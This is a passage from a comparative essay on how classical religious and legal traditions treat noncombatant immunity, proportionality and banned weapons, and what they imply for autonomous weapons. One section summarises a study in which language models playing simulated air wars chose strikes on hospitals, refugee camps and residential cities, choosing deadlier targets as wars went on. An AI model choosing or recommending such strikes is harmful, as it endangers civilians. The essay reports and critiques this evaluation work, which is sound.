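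Reichberg and colleagues report that immunity for noncombatants appears in nearly all religious traditions. The principle is that widespread, but no group of people, not even children, is on all six lists of those protected. Some of these gaps mean little. For example, the epic's armies were agreeing on rules for a battlefield where there were no children, and the bishops at Charroux were mainly worried about robbery and sacrilege.

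The traditions differ more seriously over the ordinary adult man. Deuteronomy 20 has the Israelites kill all the men of a distant city that refuses terms, and spare the women and children. Abu Bakr's list protects hermits and the infirm but leaves the status of other men open. Only the *Sima fa* protects an able-bodied man until he loses that protection by what he does. This is very close to the modern rule for civilians, though it comes from a tradition that had no contact with European law.

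### Reasons for sparing people

Overlapping lists of protected people can rest on quite different reasons. The simplest reason is that some people cannot fight, so killing them gains nothing. Infants and the bedridden are clear cases. Women and old men are less clear, because most authors who thought them unable to fight were generalising about a group.

Innocence is an ambiguous reason for sparing someone. The Latin *innocens* means "not harming", so a soldier who is shooting at someone is not innocent in that sense, however good his character. In ordinary English, "innocent" means "blameless", and a boy whose king forced him into the army may be blameless and still be harming people. Theologians who wrote that soldiers must spare the innocent mostly meant people who were doing no harm, but people keep reading the word as "blameless", with awkward results.

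Brahmins, monks and priests owe their protection at least partly to their relation to the divine, and often also to their harmlessness. A hermit, for example, has withdrawn from the world and its quarrels. The council at Charroux combined the two reasons by protecting clerics only while they were unarmed.

The protection of drummers and drivers is the strangest to a modern reader, because these men are plainly helping the army to fight. They were probably spared because a warrior won honour by defeating his equals, and a driver was not his equal. Balkaran and Dorn think the poets exempt the aged, the mentally ill and the grieving partly out of compassion, and not only because a fight with them would be unfair. For drummers, honour seems a more likely reason than compassion.

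Finally, restraint may be useful to the victor. *Seven Military Classics* (Chiu, 2024) examines the works, including the *Sima fa*, that Song-dynasty China made into a canon for training officers in the eleventh century. They advise treating the enemy's people well to split them from their ruler. One of the seven, the *Six Secret Teachings*, recommends getting these people to say that "the guilt lies with one man". They then have no reason to fight, and the invader can govern them afterwards. Chiu calls this pragmatic but "not merely so". On her reading, a conqueror's only claim to rule is his superior virtue, and he has to show it in how he fights.

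Xunzi's pupil Chen Xiao questioned this mixture of morality and advantage in a passage translated as *War and Benevolence* (2011). He asked why a benevolent man, who loves others, would discuss armies at all, when they are only good for fighting over things. Xunzi replied that someone who loves people hates to see others harm them, and that an army exists to stop violence. Soldiers who kill the people they came to rescue have failed at that purpose, so they have a reason to spare the population whether or not doing so wins its support.

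### A fighter, an adviser, a farmer and a conscript

The reasons for sparing someone lead to different conclusions when a person fits one of them and not another. A woman who takes up a bow keeps her protection if she was spared for being a woman, but not if she was spared for being weak, since she has shown that she is not weak and is now harming people as well.

Hindu texts support at least three answers to whether women may be attacked. In the epic Mahabharata, the commander Bhishma will not kill a woman "or one who was a woman before". When Arjuna shelters behind Shikhandin, whom Bhishma knows to have been a woman in an earlier life, Bhishma does not shoot, and Arjuna brings him down. In the law code of Baudhayana, the king must not fight women, children, old people or brahmins "unless they are trying to kill him". Balkaran and Dorn compare this with the modern rule on civilians who join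 the fighting. Baudhayana's exception seems narrower than the modern one, since a woman who carries messages for an ambush is not herself trying to kill anyone. In the Ramayana, another epic, prince Rama's teacher urges him not to be soft-hearted about killing a destructive female demon, because a king's son must protect all four classes of society. Balkaran and Dorn add that the verse still implies the killing is a sin.

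Most Muslim jurists permitted soldiers to kill a woman who was fighting. They relied on a report that Muhammad saw the body of a woman killed in a raid, disapproved, and forbade the killing of women and children. In one version he also remarks that she had not been fighting. Jurists took this remark as the reason for the rule, and concluded that the rule did not protect a woman who fought.

Many Muslim jurists concluded that counsel counts as fighting, so an old man who gives military advice may be attacked. Their famous precedent was Durayd ibn al-Simma, whom Muslim fighters killed at the battle of Hunayn in 630. He was too old to fight, but his tribe had carried him along in a litter for his knowledge of war, and Muhammad reportedly raised no objection to the killing. In the Mahabharata, Drona belongs to two protected groups, the aged and brahmins, but he commands an army and kills with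 great skill. The protests at his death that Balkaran and Dorn quote concern the lie that made him give up the fight and the fact that he had put down his weapons, and do not mention his age. Modern lawyers would ask how closely the advice was tied to the fighting. By that test, a civilian who plans tomorrow's ambush is taking part in the fighting, but a retired general who comments on the war from home is not.

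Muslim jurists disagreed more sharply about farmers who feed the army. Al-Awza'i, a Syrian jurist of the eighth century, held that soldiers should not kill peasants. Al-Shafi'i, who founded one of the four Sunni schools, did not exempt peasants, old men or monks in what later scholars considered his sounder opinion. Ibn Rushd, the philosopher and judge known in Europe as Averroes, traced the dispute to a disagreement about why Muslims may kill enemies in war. Some jurists held that enemies may be killed because they are able to fight, so they exempted people who were not. Others held that enemies may be killed because they are unbelievers, which gave them no such reason to extend the exemption beyond the women and children whom the Prophet had named.

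The Third Lateran Council protected peasants at work and even the animals that carried their seed. Xunzi protected crops, but it is unclear whether his rule about people who shield the guilty covers someone who sells grain to their army. The *Book of Lord Shang*, associated with his rivals in the state of Qin, shows why the question is hard. It advises a ruler to leave his subjects no way to profit except farming and no way to avoid harm except fighting. In a state run like that, every field is part of the war effort. The farmer is not to blame, because he has no choice, but his work may still contribute to the harm the army does. Modern law treats growing food as too remote from combat for him to lose his protection. The epic goes further and spares the foragers in the army's own camp.

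None of the six lists protects the conscript who is still fighting. Vitoria accepted that soldiers who follow their prince in good faith may be guiltless even when his war is unjust. Their enemies could still kill them in battle, but could not execute them afterwards merely for having fought. In the *Six Secret Teachings*, the people are meant to say that the guilt lies with one man. If it does, every conscript is blameless, yet Xunzi's army still attacks those who resist. The traditions and modern law agree almost completely on this case, and their position makes sense only if innocence means doing no harm.

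Using blame instead of harm to decide who may be attacked creates a worse problem than inconsistency about conscripts. Reichberg and colleagues note that defenders of terrorism often treat civilians as legitimate targets because they hold them responsible for what their governments do. By that reasoning, a voter is a better target than a conscript who opposed the war. A rule that lets fighters attack the blameworthy therefore gives less protection than it appears to, so those writing rules for autonomous weapons have good reason to define a target by what the person is doing.

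### What each reason would ask of a machine

An engineer building a weapon that must spare the right people needs one or more of these reasons, because each requires different evidence.

Inability to fight is the easiest criterion to detect. A camera can pick up a small body, a stoop or a crutch, though it will be less reliable with a tall boy of fourteen or someone lying down. But a machine that recognises the infirm still needs an instruction about everyone else. If engineers programmed it with Abu Bakr's list and told it to attack anyone not on it, it would kill every shepherd it found. No jurist would defend that design, and the list was never meant to be used that way, but a machine lacks the common sense with which a commander applied it.

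The default in the *Sima fa*, to leave a man alone until he resists, avoids this outcome. It also suits an unmanned weapon in one respect, because a soldier who waits for a stranger to shoot first may die, whereas the owner of a drone loses only the drone. Waiting is still dangerous if the stranger's first shot is at somebody else. The machine would also have to recognise resistance, which means judging what a person is doing rather than what kind of person he is. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or clearing a ditch before his turn to draw water. Someone who has watched the road for a month might know which. Blame is even harder to establish, because no sensor can show whether a man joined up willingly.

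Sacred status and social role are recognized by signs and local knowledge. Abu Bakr distinguished two kinds of clergy by their haircuts, a rule that image-recognition software could follow quite well. But such rules are unreliable, because anyone can shave his head or let his hair grow. A Somali guest or peace envoy may look like any other man walking towards a village, and he is safe because people there know who he is and why he has come. A weapon could respect his protection only if someone had programmed it with information about him beforehand.

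If the reason for sparing people is that it helps the victor, how much an error matters depends on who notices it. A machine that killed the wrong person unseen would not turn the population against the invader. This is a good reason not to base a treaty on usefulness alone, even though the advice in the Chinese manuals is humane and easy for ordinary commanders to understand.

### When fighters are rare

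Even if governments agree on who counts as a fighter, a classifier that is usually right can flag mostly non-fighters when fighters are rare. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both fighters and non-fighters. It correctly flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but it also flags 5% of the other 980 people, which is 49. So 49 of the 68 people it flags, or 72%, are not fighters.

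So a classifier that is right about 95% of people is wrong about most of those it flags, because so few people in the town are fighters. If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same classifier would flag 475 of them and 25 others, and only 5% of its flags would be wrong. A test on a mock battlefield with plenty of soldiers can therefore make a system look much safer than it would be in a town. To bring wrong flags in the town down to about one in ten without missing more fighters, the classifier would have to clear roughly 99.8% of the people who are not fighters.

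How much it helps to have a person check each flag depends on what that person knows. If he too is right 95% of the time, and his mistakes are independent of the machine's, he will approve about 18 of the fighters and two or three of the others. About 12% of the people he approves will not be fighters, down from 72% without the check. But this assumes he has separate evidence, such as a report from someone in the town. If he looks at the same blurred video, whatever misled the machine may mislead him. If he approves all the fighters but catches only half of the machine's mistakes, 56% of the people he approves will not be fighters. If he approves every flag because he has only a few seconds for each, the figure stays at 72%.

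A reviewer cannot catch a fighter the machine missed, because that person never appears on the reviewer's screen. Review may also fail to correct a mistaken definition of a fighter. If the people who prepared the training data labelled anyone who brought food to an armed group as a fighter, a careful reviewer applying the same definition would confirm each farmer who did so as a target. The developers would in effect have taken one side of the argument between al-Awza'i and al-Shafi'i, quite possibly without knowing that the argument existed.

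The figures also affect how far an attacker can plead a mistake. In the Mahabharata's night massacre, Ashvatthaman kills the Pandavas' children because he takes them for their fathers. Balkaran and Dorn note that modern law makes allowance for fighters who did not know they were killing civilians and did not intend to. A commander who knows that seven in ten of his system's flags are wrong can hardly make that claim about the next one. Under the First Additional Protocol's rule about doubt, a flag from this classifier would not be enough to justify an attack, since the person flagged is probably a civilian. But the Protocol gives no percentage at which doubt ends, and neither do the classical lists, which were written on the assumption that a soldier could see whether he was looking at a child.

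### Language models that choose targets

Recognising a civilian is different from deciding not to attack someone already known to be one. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested the latter decision with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The results are mainly relevant to decision-support systems, since armed forces are exploring the use of such models to draw up plans and propose strikes.

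Each test simulated a 14-turn air war among six invented nations, all played by copies of one model. On every turn, each nation could pick up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on plainly civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 through 30 simulations each, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with everything else the same.

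LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in about two-thirds of its simulation runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. The average number of civilian strikes per run was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. With so few runs, only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically clear. Six nations made three choices on each of up to 14 turns, or up to 252 choices per run, so even LLaMA-3.1 picked a civilian target in fewer than one choice in fifty. But the strikes were clustered. Gemini-2.5 attacked civilians in far fewer runs than LLaMA-3.1, but in those runs both models averaged roughly five civilian strikes, and GPT-4o averaged only slightly fewer.

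The models also chose strikes likely to kill more civilians as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an assumed number of civilian deaths, based on real strikes of that type. (A dual-use target, such as a bridge or a power station, serves both civilians and the military.) The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A check that a model passes at the start of a crisis may therefore not reliably predict its later advice.

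Region made little difference to civilian targeting, but LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 chose more dual-use targets in some settings. For example, Gemini-2.5 struck them 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. Most other regional differences were too small to separate from chance. Ten runs per model and region could easily miss a modest regional bias, as Drinkall acknowledges, so these results are weak evidence that there is none.

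The test's design may have made the models look worse than they would in use. Half of the actions on the menu were attacks, which may have encouraged violence. Drinkall did not vary the instructions to see how much the wording mattered, or compare the models with human officers playing the same game. All three models are also well behind the current ones, so the percentages don't measure what armed forces could buy today. The method is more useful than the percentages, and a government could require a similar test before adopting a system.

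In another respect the test was too easy, because the menu labelled the hospital and a model did not have to identify it. In a real war a planning system could misidentify the hospital as well as make bad choices about what to attack. Drinkall also left the six nations anonymous to isolate the effect of region, so the simulations cannot show whether a model would be quicker to target civilians of a particular nationality or religion, which is probably the bias that people in Cairo or Delhi would most want tested.

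## Proportionality: how much harm is too much

Even a targeting system that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would often detect fighters close to civilians. Proportionality governs whether it may then fire at those fighters. Several comparative studies report that the classical traditions shared this norm with modern law, but the claim is hard to check because writers use "proportionality" for at least four different ideas.

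### Four ideas with one name

Suppose a king's army is besieging a town that a neighbour has seized. Before the war, the king had to judge whether getting the town back was worth the evils a war would bring. This is proportionality in *jus ad bellum*. During the siege, a gunner can destroy the gatehouse only by killing a family who live behind it, and he must judge whether the harm to them is excessive. Once the town has surrendered, a captain wants to burn its orchards, though burning them no longer serves any military purpose. An archer has both plain and barbed arrows, and the barbs would hurt a wounded man more without putting him out of the fight any sooner.

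The captain's plan is waste, and the archer's barbs cause needless suffering. The ban on waste, which people often confuse with the gunner's problem, is much easier to satisfy because it requires only that destruction have some military use. Killing 200 villagers to reach one sentry is not waste if the sentry is in the way, yet almost anyone would call it excessive. That judgment requires comparing the harm with the gain and accepting that a real gain can be too small to justify the harm.

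Article 51(5)(b) of the First Additional Protocol prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in a study of customary law, find that the same rule binds all parties in civil wars as well as wars between states. The ICRC adds that incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker has also taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it. The article's wording covers only civilians, so an attacker who reads the rule literally need not count wounded soldiers lying around a machine-gunner.

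The rule against needless suffering has its own legal history, which Meyrowitz (1994) traces in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 to the 1977 Protocol. The rule protects soldiers too, and mostly concerns particular weapons.

### Two Christian answers about foreseen deaths

Vitoria comes closest to the modern rule. In his 1539 lecture he held that nobody may deliberately kill the innocent, but that a commander may sometimes kill them knowingly. His example is an assault on a fortress where cannon fire will hit innocent people along with the garrison. If that were always wrong, he argued, nobody could wage war even against the guilty. He also allowed defenders under a wrongful siege to fire into the attackers' camp even if children were in it.

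He then set two limits. There must be no other means of carrying on the war, and the resulting evils must not be greater than those the war would avert. If taking the fortress would have little effect on the war's outcome, it is wrong to kill many innocent people to reach a few guilty ones. This requires weighing the harm of an assault against its benefit, so an assault may be useful and still be wrong.

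Vitoria's rule is close to Article 51(5)(b) but differs in two ways. Vitoria measured the gain by its effect on the whole war, while the modern rule measures it by the advantage expected from the attack. Destroying a garrison in a remote valley could be a clear tactical success without affecting the rest of the war. Vitoria would forbid the attack if many innocents would die, but a modern lawyer might not. He also permitted such harm only in a just war, while the modern rule applies equally to both sides.

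Vitoria treated the harm done by the whole war as a separate question. If the king of France had a right to Milan but could retake it only by causing terrible suffering in both France and Milan, he would have to give up his claim. Vitoria also did not think that comparing numbers always settles whether killing is allowed. He considered whether Christians could kill the children of their Muslim enemies, who would probably grow up to fight them, and answered that it is intolerable to kill anyone for a future fault.

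Thomas Aquinas, whom Vitoria often followed, may have allowed no weighing of innocent deaths against other goods. Weiss (2017), in *Aquinas's opposition to killing the innocent*, argues that Aquinas forbade any act that a person could foresee would kill an innocent, even if he did not intend the death. The best evidence is his use of a parable in Matthew's gospel. Some servants want to pull up the weeds in a field, but their master tells them to wait because they would uproot the wheat too. The servants can foresee this harm, though they do not intend it. Aquinas concluded that rulers must let the wicked live if killing them would also kill the good, and leave their punishment to God. On Weiss's reading, one foreseeable innocent death rules out an act, whatever good it would do. Vitoria cited the same parable at the end of his discussion, but made an exception for cases where a just war could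 not otherwise go on.

Aquinas never explicitly applied this principle to war, as Weiss acknowledges. Other scholars have assumed that he accepted unintended deaths, and Richard Hartigan thought Aquinas took them so much for granted that he didn't need to discuss them. Weiss replies that Aquinas compared war with the punishment of criminals at home, and would have mentioned an exception if he had wanted one. This is plausible, but his silence is weak evidence for either view. Sieges were common in the thirteenth century, and a theologian who thought most of them unlawful would have had good reason to say so.

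Weiss also notes that Augustine, on both main readings, accepted foreseen deaths of innocents in a just war. A Catholic who defends a limit on autonomous weapons therefore has to choose between Aquinas, who may forbid every foreseen civilian death, and Vitoria, who permits some.

### Catapults and captives in Islamic law

Muslim jurists considered the mangonel, a catapult that threw heavy stones over a wall onto whoever was behind it. According to Al-Dawoody, they unanimously permitted its use against a fortress when military necessity required it. Some disapproved of night attacks, in which soldiers could not see whom they were hitting, and others permitted them, but both excused any resulting deaths of women and children as incidental. In one report, the Prophet avoids night attacks. In another, someone asks him about night attacks that might kill women and children, and he does not forbid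 them.

These rulings require that an attack be necessary, but they don't require weighing its harm against the military gain. A commander who could take a fortress only with mangonels would meet the condition whether there were five families inside or five hundred. The jurists sometimes varied how much necessity they required. Abou El Fadl's *The Rules of Killing at War* (1999) reports that when the enemy were Muslim rebels with a plausible grievance, an army could use mangonels and flooding only if this was absolutely necessary. Some jurists wanted a similar limit in wars against non-Muslims. Mangonels do the same damage in either war, so a stricter rule for fighting rebels must depend on who the enemy is.

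The debate on *tatarrus*, the use of people as shields, comes closer to weighing harm against military need. The enemy might shelter behind their own women and children, or behind captured Muslims or non-Muslim subjects of the Islamic state. Most jurists allowed soldiers to shoot in both cases if it was necessary, provided they aimed at the fighters and tried to miss the shields. A minority forbade shooting when the shields were Muslims or protected subjects. Al-Dawoody remarks that such aiming seems impossible in practice, at least with a mangonel.

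The jurists also disagreed strongly about what counted as necessity. In the eleventh century, al-Mawardi and al-Shirazi thought the risk of a Muslim defeat was enough. Al-Qurtubi, in the thirteenth, required a danger that the whole Muslim nation would fall into enemy hands.

The theologian and jurist al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, gave the strictest well-known analysis in his book on legal theory, the *Mustasfa*. He asked when a jurist may reason from public benefit if no text settles the matter. According to Islam.wiki, an online encyclopedia, he generally required that the benefit be essential and universal, and that no explicit text contradict it. In the shield case he also required certainty.

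In that case, unbelievers advance behind Muslim captives. If the defenders hold their fire, the enemy will overrun the lands of Islam, kill all the Muslims and then kill the captives too. If the defenders shoot, they will kill Muslims who have done nothing wrong. Al-Ghazali allowed them to shoot because the benefit met his three conditions:

1. It was necessary, because the defenders had no other way to save themselves.
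2. It was certain, or nearly so, that holding fire would lead to the disaster.
3. It was universal, because it concerned the whole Muslim community and not just some of its members.

He then described cases in which killing is not allowed. If the enemy hold a fortress and shelter behind one Muslim, the army may not shoot, because it can do without the fortress and cannot be sure of taking it. People in a sinking boat may not throw one person overboard to save the rest, because the people in the boat are not the whole community.

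Al-Ghazali did compare losses, and it mattered to him that the captives would die anyway. But under Article 51(5)(b), a larger gain can justify greater harm, whereas under al-Ghazali's conditions, only the community's survival can justify killing even one captive. His conditions would strongly support restricting autonomous weapons, except that his captives are Muslims. The defender in Cairo would have to argue that the same conditions protect the enemy's own children, for whom most jurists accepted a looser test.

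The looser test can also be abused. Al-Dawoody warns that people now exploit the old rulings on indiscriminate weapons to justify attacks on civilians, and even compare mangonels with chemical weapons.

### Orchards, wells and harvests

Deuteronomy 20:19–20 forbids an army besieging a city to fell its fruit trees. Soldiers may eat the fruit and may build siegeworks from trees that bear none. The Hebrew text includes the question of whether a tree is a man, that it should come under siege. The thirteenth-century commentator Nachmanides took the law to forbid only destruction that the siege did not require. In 2 Kings, the prophet Elisha tells an allied army that it will fell every good tree in Moab and stop up the springs, which seems to conflict with the law.

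The rabbis extended this law into a general ban on waste, *bal tashchit* ("do not destroy"), which also applies in peacetime. Maimonides applied it to anyone who smashes dishes, tears clothes, pulls down a building, blocks a spring or spoils food for the sake of destruction. But he permitted felling a fruit tree that damages others or is worth more as timber. In the Talmud, the teacher Rav forbids felling a palm that still yields one *kav* of dates, roughly one or two litres.

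None of this involves weighing harm to people against military gain. Maimonides also ruled that an army should surround a city on only three sides, so that anyone who wants to escape can. This rule would save far more lives than sparing the orchards, but it is closer to what modern lawyers call precaution than to proportionality.

Islamic sources have a similar rule and an equally awkward precedent. Abu Bakr's instructions also forbid cutting down fruit trees, destroying buildings, and killing sheep or camels except for food. Yet in 625 Muhammad ordered his men to cut palms belonging to the Banu al-Nadir, a Jewish tribe under siege near Medina. Someone from the tribe protested that this was *fasad*, corruption or mischief in the land, which Muhammad himself condemned. Al-Dawoody and Thynne report in *Of date palms and dialogue* that some of the Muslims also had doubts, and that a verse of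 the Qur'an then approved the cutting. They stress that the men did little damage, since one early historian counted two trees and other authorities counted six. They suggest that the men cut the palms to force a surrender or because the trees were in the way.

Al-Awza'i forbade all wanton destruction in enemy territory as *fasad*. Most jurists allowed soldiers to destroy property when military necessity required it, though al-Shafi'i and Ibn Hazm gave more protection to living things such as horses, cattle and bees. Abou El Fadl reports the view that a person must answer to God for destroying even a bird without cause.

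James Turner Johnson argued that the jurists spared women, children and crops because they were potentially valuable to Muslims, who might capture them. If so, the rules had little to do with harm to civilians. Abou El Fadl thinks this grossly overstates the case. The jurists also protected hermits, the insane and the disabled, who were worth nothing as slaves. And they required an army that could not carry its captives home to release them, even though the captives might then help the enemy. Abou El Fadl's reply is convincing about people but less so about orchards, which a victor could hope to own.

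Chinese texts contain some of the broadest limits on ravaging land. The order in the *Sima fa* that protects the old and the young also forbids soldiers to burn houses, cut down woods, or carry off livestock, grain and tools. It has no exception for useful destruction, so it is stricter than a ban on wasteful destruction, at least on paper. The *Six Secret Teachings* also tells a general not to burn people's stores or destroy their homes. But this advice comes in a chapter on taking a city by cutting off its food, which starves the people inside even if their granaries are left standing.

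Mozi used numbers to weigh harm against gain. He argued that attacking a city whose inner wall is three *li* long (a little over a kilometre) may kill thousands or tens of thousands of people, while large states already have more land than people to fill it. The attacker therefore sacrifices scarce people to gain more surplus land. This is an argument against starting the war, not advice to a general about how many townspeople he may kill to take a particular gate.

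### Whether the traditions share the modern rule

| Source | Harm in question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(5)(b) | Incidental harm to civilians | Weigh it against the gain from the attack |
| Vitoria | Foreseen deaths of innocents | No other means, and weigh them against the effect on the war |
| Aquinas, on Weiss's reading | Foreseen deaths of innocents | Forbidden without weighing |
| Jurists on mangonels | Deaths inside a fortress | Military necessity |
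| Al-Ghazali | Deaths of Muslim captives | Only to save the whole community |
| Deuteronomy and the rabbis | Fruit trees, later other useful things | No waste |
| Abu Bakr and al-Awza'i | Trees, buildings, animals | Mostly no waste |
| *Sima fa* | Houses, woods, livestock, grain | Forbidden without weighing |
| Mozi | All the losses of a war | Weigh them against what the war gains |

Only Vitoria and the modern rule call for weighing incidental deaths against military gain case by case. Modern law descends partly from Vitoria's school of thought, so the two did not arrive at this rule independently.

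Many scholars see more agreement than this. Reichberg and colleagues report wide acceptance of proportionality, but their examples are nuclear weapons, which would fail almost any test. In his Articles of War essay on Islamic law, Al-Dawoody writes that modern proportionality is "echoed" in the deliberations of the classical jurists. That is fair if he means that the jurists shared the concern. They knew that mangonels killed people who should have been spared, and they wanted a justification. But they usually accepted necessity as the justification, and necessity sets no upper limit on deaths.

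Other scholarship suggests that the modern idea of proportionality is easy to read into older texts. Weiss argues that later writers did this with Aquinas, turning his remarks on self-defence into a general permission for unintended killing. Abou El Fadl does find a balancing test among Muslim jurists, who weighed likely evils against likely benefits, but mainly in discussions of rebellion and of enjoining good and forbidding evil. He compares it with proportionality in *jus ad bellum*. *Just Peace or Just War?* (2026), an article in Catholic social thought, describes proportionality in the conduct of war as a later development even in the Christian tradition, though it also finds the principle in early Islamic thought.

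The traditions agree that an attacker needs a reason for the harm he does and that destruction for its own sake is wrong. That is enough to condemn using a drone to burn a harvest for no purpose, but not to decide whether the drone may destroy a rocket launcher next to an occupied house.

### A number for the machine

Modern law does not supply the missing standard either. While attending a 2007 course for US Army lawyers about to deploy to Iraq, Wright asked a panel of an Israeli military planner, an ICRC legal adviser and an American commentator whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" means. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely "unreasonable". There is also no common unit for comparing a child's life with a radar station, so the comparison is unlike weighing collateral damage against military advantage on a scale, an image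 that Boogaard (2019) describes as tempting in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*.

In a hypothetical case, planners give a target a value of 10 and expect an attack on it to kill two civilians. One commander accepts one civilian death for every 3 units of value, which allows up to three deaths, so he attacks. A second commander accepts one for every 8 units, which allows only one death, so she does not attack. Both are applying Article 51(5)(b), and they agree on every fact.

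A human commander can decide such cases for a whole career without stating a rate. A machine that decides for itself whether to attack needs a procedure that turns its estimates into a yes or a no. In this example, a yes from any procedure means accepting one death per 5 units of value. This holds even if engineers never write down a rate and the system is trained on commanders' past decisions, because it will learn whatever rates those commanders used.

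No tradition supplies the rate. On Weiss's reading, Aquinas would forbid the attack at any value. If the two civilians were Muslim captives, al-Ghazali would forbid it at a value of 10 or 1,000, unless the whole community would otherwise perish. Most of the jurists who wrote on mangonels would permit it if it was necessary. Vitoria would ask whether there was another way and how much the target mattered to the war, but he gave no amounts more exact than "many" and "few". The only precise threshold in this material is Rav's, for protecting a date palm.

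There is still a good argument for writing a threshold down. The machine will apply one in any case, and if it is explicit, lawyers, legislators and foreign governments can see it and object to it. A fixed number also treats people in similar circumstances alike, whereas the second commander might become more like the first after a week of losses. Yulianto and Mufid, who compare proportionality in Islamic jurisprudence and international law, complain of a lack of transparency in military decisions, and publishing the threshold would help with that. Armed forces have already used such numbers for some purposes. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed the defence secretary's approval for air strikes expected to kill more than about 30 civilians, though that figure determined who had to decide, not whether the strike was lawful.

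The first objection is that the rule depends on its inputs. If an analyst raises the target's value from 10 to 16, the stricter commander's rule permits two deaths, even though the threshold hasn't changed. An average also hides risk, because two certain deaths and a one-in-ten chance of killing 20 people both count as two expected deaths. A rule that judges each attack separately can approve a hundred of them, with 200 dead, without anyone asking Vitoria's question about what they contribute to the war. And an enemy who learns the rate can put one more family beside each launcher. That is a reason to keep the number secret, but secrecy would remove much of the benefit of having it.

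Another objection is that the just war tradition is not designed for judging whether a particular use of force is just in general. *The jus in bello in historical and philosophical perspective* makes this argument and quotes the theologian Oliver O'Donovan, who thinks we can justify or criticise the acts of generals and soldiers only from the point of view of those who performed them. An engineer who sets a rate two years before a battle does not share the point of view of anyone in it.

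Leaving the final decision to a person only partly avoids the problem. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, makes proportionality a principle for decision-support systems and requires that a human remain the sole final decision-maker. But if such a system ranks targets partly by expected civilian deaths, its designers have already chosen how much each death lowers a target's rank, and the officer who decides may see only the top of the list.

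The arguments on both sides support using a number as a ceiling, not as permission to attack. The machine could never attack above the ceiling, and a person would still have to judge any attack below it. If the weapon attacks without that human judgement, the easiest ceiling to defend across traditions is zero expected civilian deaths, since Aquinas, Vitoria, al-Ghazali and the Protocol would all allow an attack on a lawful target that harms nobody else. No real attack is that safe, though, so engineers would still have to decide whether a 1% chance of killing a bystander counts as zero.

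## Forbidden weapons and forbidden deception

A limit on expected deaths restricts how an army uses a weapon but leaves the weapon itself lawful. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons usually want to prohibit the weapons themselves, however carefully armies use them. Classical authors made rules of this kind, forbidding poisoned, barbed and burning arrows and, in one famous case, crossbows. These bans had different purposes, and armies ignored several of them.

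### Manu's four weapons

Verse 7.90 of Manu's law code tells a king not to strike his enemies in battle with concealed weapons, or with arrows that are barbed, poisoned or on fire. It gives no reasons. *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi* (Jha, 1920) translates both the verse and the early medieval commentator's notes. Medhatithi explains that a concealed weapon has a wooden exterior and a sharp blade inside. He says that a barbed arrow is hard to pull out, and that pulling it out tears flesh the arrow had not touched. He only defines the terms for poisoned and burning arrows.

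The notes suggest that barbs are forbidden because they are cruel and hidden blades because they are deceitful. But Medhatithi also introduces the verse as a rule with "superphysical results", meaning that keeping or breaking it affects the warrior's fate after death. Similarly, in a Mahabharata passage that Balkaran and Dorn quote, the fighters use no barbed, poisoned or "crooked-flying" arrows because they all want to win heaven and glory through fair fight. A warrior who believes this has a reason to keep the rule even when nobody is watching and his enemy has broken it. This motive would be hard to transfer to an engineer in a drone factory, who does not expect to win heaven through fair fight.

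Manu's rule against poison is about weapons in combat. Later in the same chapter, he advises a king besieging a town to keep spoiling its fodder, food, water and fuel. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, therefore overstates the rule by calling it a comprehensive ban on poison. The evidence on compliance is thin and mostly discouraging. The Arthashastra includes recipes for poisonous smoke. Watts also quotes a history of Alexander the Great's Indian campaign, in which the defenders of the city of Harmatelia smeared their swords with something so deadly that even a scratch could kill. That was in the 320s BCE, probably before Manu's code existed, so it shows a practice the code opposed rather than a breach of it.

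### The council of 1139

Canon 29 of the Second Lateran Council forbids the use of a "deadly and God-detested art" against Christians, under penalty of anathema, a solemn exclusion from the Church. Translators disagree about which art. In *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of the ban, Marek (2023) takes it to mean shooting with crossbows and bows. The English version in the Medieval Sourcebook refers to slingers and archers, and its translator thought the bishops meant a kind of tournament in which men shot for wagers. The council condemned tournaments in a separate canon, which makes the tournament reading less likely.

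The canon had forerunners. Marek reports that an English synod in 1076 set a year's penance for a soldier who had killed a man but three forty-day periods for an archer, presumably because an archer seldom knew whom he had hit. Pope Urban II banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097.

Historians have had to guess at the bishops' reasons. Watts emphasises the threat to the social order, since a crossbow could pierce the best armour and took little training to use. Others point to the mercenaries who often carried the weapon. Marek doubts this, because the council did not mention mercenaries, and thinks the bishops were trying to limit war itself. The social-order explanation is popular, but it fits poorly with a canon that also covered ordinary bows, which were ancient. Cruelty explains the ban no better, because the canon did not protect non-Christians, whom a bolt hurts just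 as much.

Most church lawyers later came to hold that a just war permitted any weapon, so the ban covered only unjust wars. Some disagreed, including Raymond of Peñafort, who put the canon into Pope Gregory IX's official collection of church law in 1234. Since nearly every ruler thinks his own war is just, a ban limited to unjust wars restrains almost nobody. A treaty that allowed autonomous weapons only in self-defence would restrain almost nobody for the same reason.

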